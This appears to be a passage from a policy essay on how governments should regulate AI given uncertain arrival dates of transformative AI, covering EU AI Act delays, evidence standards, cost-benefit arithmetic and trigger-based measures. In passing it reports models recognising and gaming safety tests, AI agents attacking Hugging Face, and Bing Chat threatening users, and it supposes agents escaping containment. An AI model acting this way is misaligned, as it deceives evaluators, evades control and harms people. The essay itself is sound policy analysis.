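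The EU has delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the starting date has moved from August 2026 to December 2027, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it has moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to the chart in Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

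| Rule | Proposed | Enforceable or in effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU duties for AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| EU law postponing the high-risk duties | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
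| New York's RAISE Act | Early 2025 | January 2027 | Just under 2 years |

The first row somewhat overstates the delay, because the 2021 proposal didn't cover general-purpose models, which legislators added during the negotiations. The fourth row shows that the EU can move quickly when a change is narrow and a deadline is close. The European Parliament voted on the postponement on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026), and the postponement took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

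After a law passes, somebody still has to write technical standards and hire staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the European Commission wanted to tie the delay of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules to whether the standards were ready. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that member states had to name a national contact point for the Act by August 2025, but the official list had only eight of the 27 by March 2026. Lawfare also cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

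American states have been faster. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, passed the legislature within months of its introduction. Illinois has an audit law, though audits are useful only if enough people are qualified to do them.

A narrow law may take about two years and a broad one five to seven. Under the same forecast, there may be enough time for a reporting rule but far too little for a full licensing system.

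### The evidence dilemma

Starting early means making laws on weak evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and guided by over 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may get stuck with measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

The report became an example of the problem it describes. It covers research published before December 2025. Within a year of that cutoff, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and METR had concluded that AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic. A government that relied only on the report, the most careful summary available, would have missed both.

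More time doesn't guarantee better evidence. Bengio and his colleagues warn that models have become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so evaluators may miss dangerous abilities. A clean test result in 2028 could therefore be weaker evidence of safety than one in 2024.

Google DeepMind researchers proposed a compromise in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They accept that early precautions are more likely to backfire, but they don't think it is safe to wait for conclusive evidence of severe harms. They would put off addressing some other risks until more is known about the relevant AI abilities, since those concerns may prove unfounded. They expect to see those risks coming in time, provided that safety research speeds up along with AI. It may not. If AI doubles the pace of work on new models but helps much less with safety, there will be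 less time to deal with the deferred risks.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, put more weight on the danger of acting too early. They argued that any "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They still wanted more disclosure by developers, an early warning system, and research on how much risk AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They were writing during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from large models, which the governor vetoed a few days later.

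Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to get. They distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring packets to list nutrition facts is process regulation. Uncertainty about whether an ingredient is harmful may be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require the label.

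Without such rules, companies have an incentive not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. If every developer must document its risks, and a court can compare one company's records with another's, a company can no longer protect itself by keeping quiet. The paper lists 15 measures of this sort, including registration of the most capable models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place, and the US and the UK had one each.

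Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' long campaigns to delay regulation. The comparison shows that companies can abuse a demand for proof, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong here. Tobacco companies were disputing harm that doctors had already measured, and nobody has measured an AI catastrophe. The paper's better example is the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded. A clean safety record can be very weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

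Both groups want developers to disclose more, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In July 2025, 20 scholars, including many of the 2024 group, recommended in *Science* that governments encourage testing before release, require more transparency and protect independent researchers (announced in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, 2025). These recommendations overlap heavily with the list of 15. The main dispute is over expensive or restrictive measures, such as limits on training.

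### When a measure is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how much the date matters for such measures. Suppose a measure costs *C*, and *p* is the probability that transformative AI arrives within five years. If it does arrive, *L* is the expected harm, and the measure cuts that harm by a share *e*. The measure pays when

*p* · *e* · *L* > *C*, or equally when *L*/*C* > 1/(*p* · *e*).

Here *L* is an average over all possible outcomes, including those where nothing goes wrong. For illustration, a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs $50 trillion, a little under half of what the world produces in a year, gives an *L* of $500 billion. The table assumes the measure prevents 5% of the harm.

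| Chance of arrival within five years | *L*/*C* must exceed | Most the measure can cost if *L* is $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (median 24 years away) | 154 | $3.25 billion |
| 25% (median 12 years away) | 80 | $6.25 billion |
| 60% (someone who accepts the five-year forecast) | 33 | $15 billion |

People with very different timelines should therefore agree about many measures. All three would pay for this one if it cost less than $3.25 billion and reject it if it cost more than $15 billion, so they would disagree only if the cost fell in between.

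Raising the probability from 13% to 60% increases the acceptable cost of a policy less than fivefold. Estimates of the harm differ by much more. Raising the estimated chance of catastrophe from 1% to 10% increases the acceptable cost tenfold, whatever the timeline. Many people who argue about dates may actually disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

Hiring supervisors is easy to justify on these numbers. The 160 people recommended for the AI Office would cost $160 million over five years if each cost $200,000 a year. Even at 13%, they would be worth the money if they prevented 0.25% of the expected harm.

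The rule is least reliable for measures that could make things worse. Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of cutting the harm by 15% and a 40% chance of raising it by 10%, perhaps because it drives development to a less careful country. On average it cuts harm by 5%, as in the table. If the chance of success is only 40%, the average effect is zero, and no amount of danger makes the measure worth adopting. High stakes therefore don't justify every precaution, because a huge *L* also magnifies the damage from a bad policy.

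The rule also leaves out everything after December 2031. Trained inspectors would still be useful if AI arrived in 2038, so a measure that narrowly fails the test may still be worth funding.

### The value of waiting

A government may also be able to wait and learn more before it spends the money. Whether that works depends on how quickly it can act once it has learned more. Suppose a licensing system for frontier models costs $10 billion, takes three years to build, and would prevent $25 billion of expected harm if it were ready before transformative AI arrived. Assume that the median time to arrival is 12 years, that the yearly chance of arrival is constant, and, generously, that by December 2028 somebody will be able to tell when transformative AI will arrive. The calculation counts only benefits up to the end of 2031.

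| Strategy | System ready | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | December 2029 | −$7.7 billion |
| Wait two years, then build if AI is coming | December 2031 | Nothing |
| Spend $0.5 billion on preparation, wait two years, then build within a year if AI is coming | December 2029 | $0.9 billion |

Building now is a bad bet because the system would help only if AI arrives between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031, and the chance of that is only about 9%. Waiting fails because the system would be ready too late. The third strategy works because the government pays the full cost only in that 9% of cases, and its early preparation has cut two years from the building time. This preparation might include drafting the law, training inspectors and agreeing on technical standards.

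Real signals are much less reliable than the one in this example, so waiting would gain less. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and still wasn't sure what was causing the acceleration. But the example shows that waiting helps only if the government has prepared, and "wait and see" proposals usually leave out that preparation.

Measures that a government can undo are safer to try early. It can end a six-month delay to a model's release at any time, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A law can include an expiry date, so that supporters have to justify renewing it.

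Some measures are harder to undo than they look. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about catastrophic risks, supports a moratorium on superintelligence, but told the podcaster Wiblin in July 2026 that one could backfire. Chips might accumulate during the moratorium, and many developers could end up just below the limit, ready to race once governments lifted it.

### What a false alarm costs

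Policymakers who act on a date that turns out to be wrong waste money and leave officials less time for other problems. A hurried law may also protect existing companies. Something similar happened in the 1980s, when the US spent heavily on AI after warnings about Japan's Fifth Generation project, which then missed its main goals.

The loss of trust may be worse. Ord warns in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people tend to treat a named year as a deadline, even when the forecaster meant it as a median, and dismiss the whole group when that year passes. He expects some of this in 2027 because of the *AI 2027* scenario.

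Someone who sees a 25% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2031, but tells ministers "we don't have five years", has a 75% chance of looking wrong in January 2032. The same ministers may then ignore the next warning, even if transformative AI arrives in 2034. "There is a one in four chance by the end of 2031" is less dramatic, but it wouldn't be discredited if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then.

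Under the decision rule, a 25% probability is enough to justify a lot, and governments already spend money on less likely dangers, including floods and wars. Campaigners may still answer that nobody acts on "one in four". Exaggerating the probability attracts some attention now, but it weakens later warnings that may matter more.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038. He uses the term for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years.

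Ord argues that everyone should have a similarly broad forecast. Well-informed people still disagree after years of argument, so it would be odd to be confident that only one's own side is seeing clearly. Most of these people have broad forecasts themselves. When Ord wrote the essay, Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave AI that matches top experts at nearly everything a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. It would be a mistake to plan only for the next term because it has the highest probability.

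Forethought's essay describes two mistakes that Ord thinks are common in government. One is to hear that the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain and pick whichever date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty goes away, which probably won't happen until AI is already changing the world and only hasty, crude responses are left.

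Ord recommends that governments hedge against transformative AI arriving early, when society is least prepared, while some people work on projects that take longer. He once thought there was no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But a one in five chance of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about 20%. The same reasoning applies to a new research field or a treaty.

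Verifying agreements is a good example of work that needs to start early. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union needed to prove to each other that they had given up bombers. Ord told Wiblin that somebody eventually thought of sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces in the open, where the other side could photograph them. He complains that people who have spent less than a day on the problem now say an AI agreement is impossible to verify.

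Some policies help only if transformative AI arrives at a particular time. Limits on selling advanced chips to China may preserve an American lead if the crucial years are 2027 and 2028, but by 2035 they may have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own. Anyone who supports these limits as part of an urgent plan should say how they expect the limits to work if transformative AI arrives later.

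A large community can spread its effort more easily than a single government can, because researchers can divide themselves between early and late dates, while a parliament can't partly enact a pause. New evidence can also justify narrowing a broad forecast. Ord gave his interview four months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and that assessment should move at least some probability towards earlier dates.

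Some campaigners for a pause think arguing about timelines does more harm than good. They say it leads some people to give up a project that would do the most good in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse, while others put off acting until the next forecast. They also argue that a policy that makes sense only if AI arrives in exactly the predicted year was probably a poor policy to begin with.

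They are right about policies that are cheap or that work across a wide range of dates. But forecasts still matter for moderately expensive measures and for anything that takes years to build. Forecasts also matter to people who haven't thought about the subject. A finance minister, for example, will reasonably ask why AI deserves money this year.

### Measures that are justified now

Governments can justify three measures without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. They should require companies to report serious incidents, give qualified outsiders access to the most capable models and their development records, and build up enough staff to respond when something goes wrong. All three impose little burden compared with the possible harm, help with existing problems and produce evidence for later decisions.

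The case for reporting has strengthened since the summer. The Daily Maverick column notes that Switzerland's cyber security centre has confirmed break-ins by attackers using AI agents, some at organisations that run critical infrastructure. Britain's cyber agency has seen a marked increase in such attacks since September. Many of the weaknesses exploited were familiar, so repairing old systems would help even if AI stopped improving.

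Outside access is necessary because companies hold most of the evidence and choose what to publish. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what caused it. METR's access to Anthropic is a big improvement on that, but it is voluntary, and a less cooperative company could refuse.

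There are reasonable objections. Paperwork can burden small companies, although governments can limit the duties to the few developers of frontier models. Each outsider with access could leak a trade secret or a dangerous method. Companies may also fear that the information they share will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the proper role of evidence.

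Capacity is the easiest of the three to neglect, because a government can pass a law and put off hiring the staff. The EU's missing contact points are an example. Preparation also includes plans for jobs and incomes. The *Daily Maverick* columnist wants South Africa to test its economic policies against much more disruptive scenarios than it does today.

### Measures that need a trigger

Compulsory slowdowns, licences and halts to training cost far more and could backfire badly. A government can decide in advance what evidence would be enough to justify them. Bommasani and colleagues suggested a "blueprint" that matches possible developments to responses, so that people who disagree about which developments will happen can still agree on how to respond to each. The examples below are illustrative, and their thresholds are debatable.

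| Measure | Possible trigger | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| A compulsory wait before a company uses a new model for its own research | Outside investigators find that AI has more than tripled the company's pace of progress | Two later investigations find a lower figure |
| A licence for each new frontier model | Evaluators find that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack alone, in spite of its safeguards | New safeguards pass repeated outside tests |
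| A halt to the largest training runs | AI agents escape and do serious damage, and the developer can't show that it would stop them next time | Outsiders confirm that the developer can contain its agents |

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose an ability doubles every four months and a government needs a year to act. The ability will double three times in that year, so the trigger has to be set at an eighth of the dangerous level. If the government thought a time horizon of 160 hours was dangerous, it would have to set the trigger at 20 hours, which the best models passed in 2026. If the response took five years, the ability would double 15 times, and the trigger would have to be set at less than a thirty-thousandth of the dangerous level, which nobody could choose sensibly. Legislators would do better to pass the law in advance and leave its strongest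 powers unused until the trigger is met.

An early trigger will sometimes go off by mistake. METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was too noisy to show whether the model had passed 20 hours. Requiring two different kinds of evidence would prevent some false alarms but would also take longer. One good measurement might be enough to justify a six-week delay, since a mistaken delay of that length does limited damage. A halt to all large training runs should require much more evidence.

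Even after seeing Anthropic's records, METR couldn't say for certain whether the company had crossed the thresholds in its own scaling policy. A company can keep working while it disputes whether it has reached a threshold, so a law that sets one should also say who measures and who decides whether it has been reached.

### What should lower the urgency

An uneventful year should change people's minds less than they might expect. Suppose someone is evenly split between two views, one giving a 60% chance of transformative AI within five years and the other 13%, and both spread that chance evenly over the years. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2027, their confidence in the 60% view should fall only from 50% to 47%. After five uneventful years, it should be about 31%.

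Measurements inside companies could lower it much sooner. The strongest reason to hurry in late 2026 is that AI's help with research may compound. If outside investigators with good access found in 2027 and again in 2028 that AI's contribution had stopped growing, governments could reasonably postpone the most expensive preparations. They would also have some reason to wait if models kept improving at coding and maths for a long time but remained poor at choosing research questions.

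A fall in incidents would be reassuring about safety if agents had become more capable in the meantime and outsiders were still looking for problems. Without outside access, the fall might only mean that companies had stopped reporting incidents. A fall in investment should lower the urgency less, since developers could still find better methods. Governments would be wise to use the extra time to finish hiring and training their inspectors.
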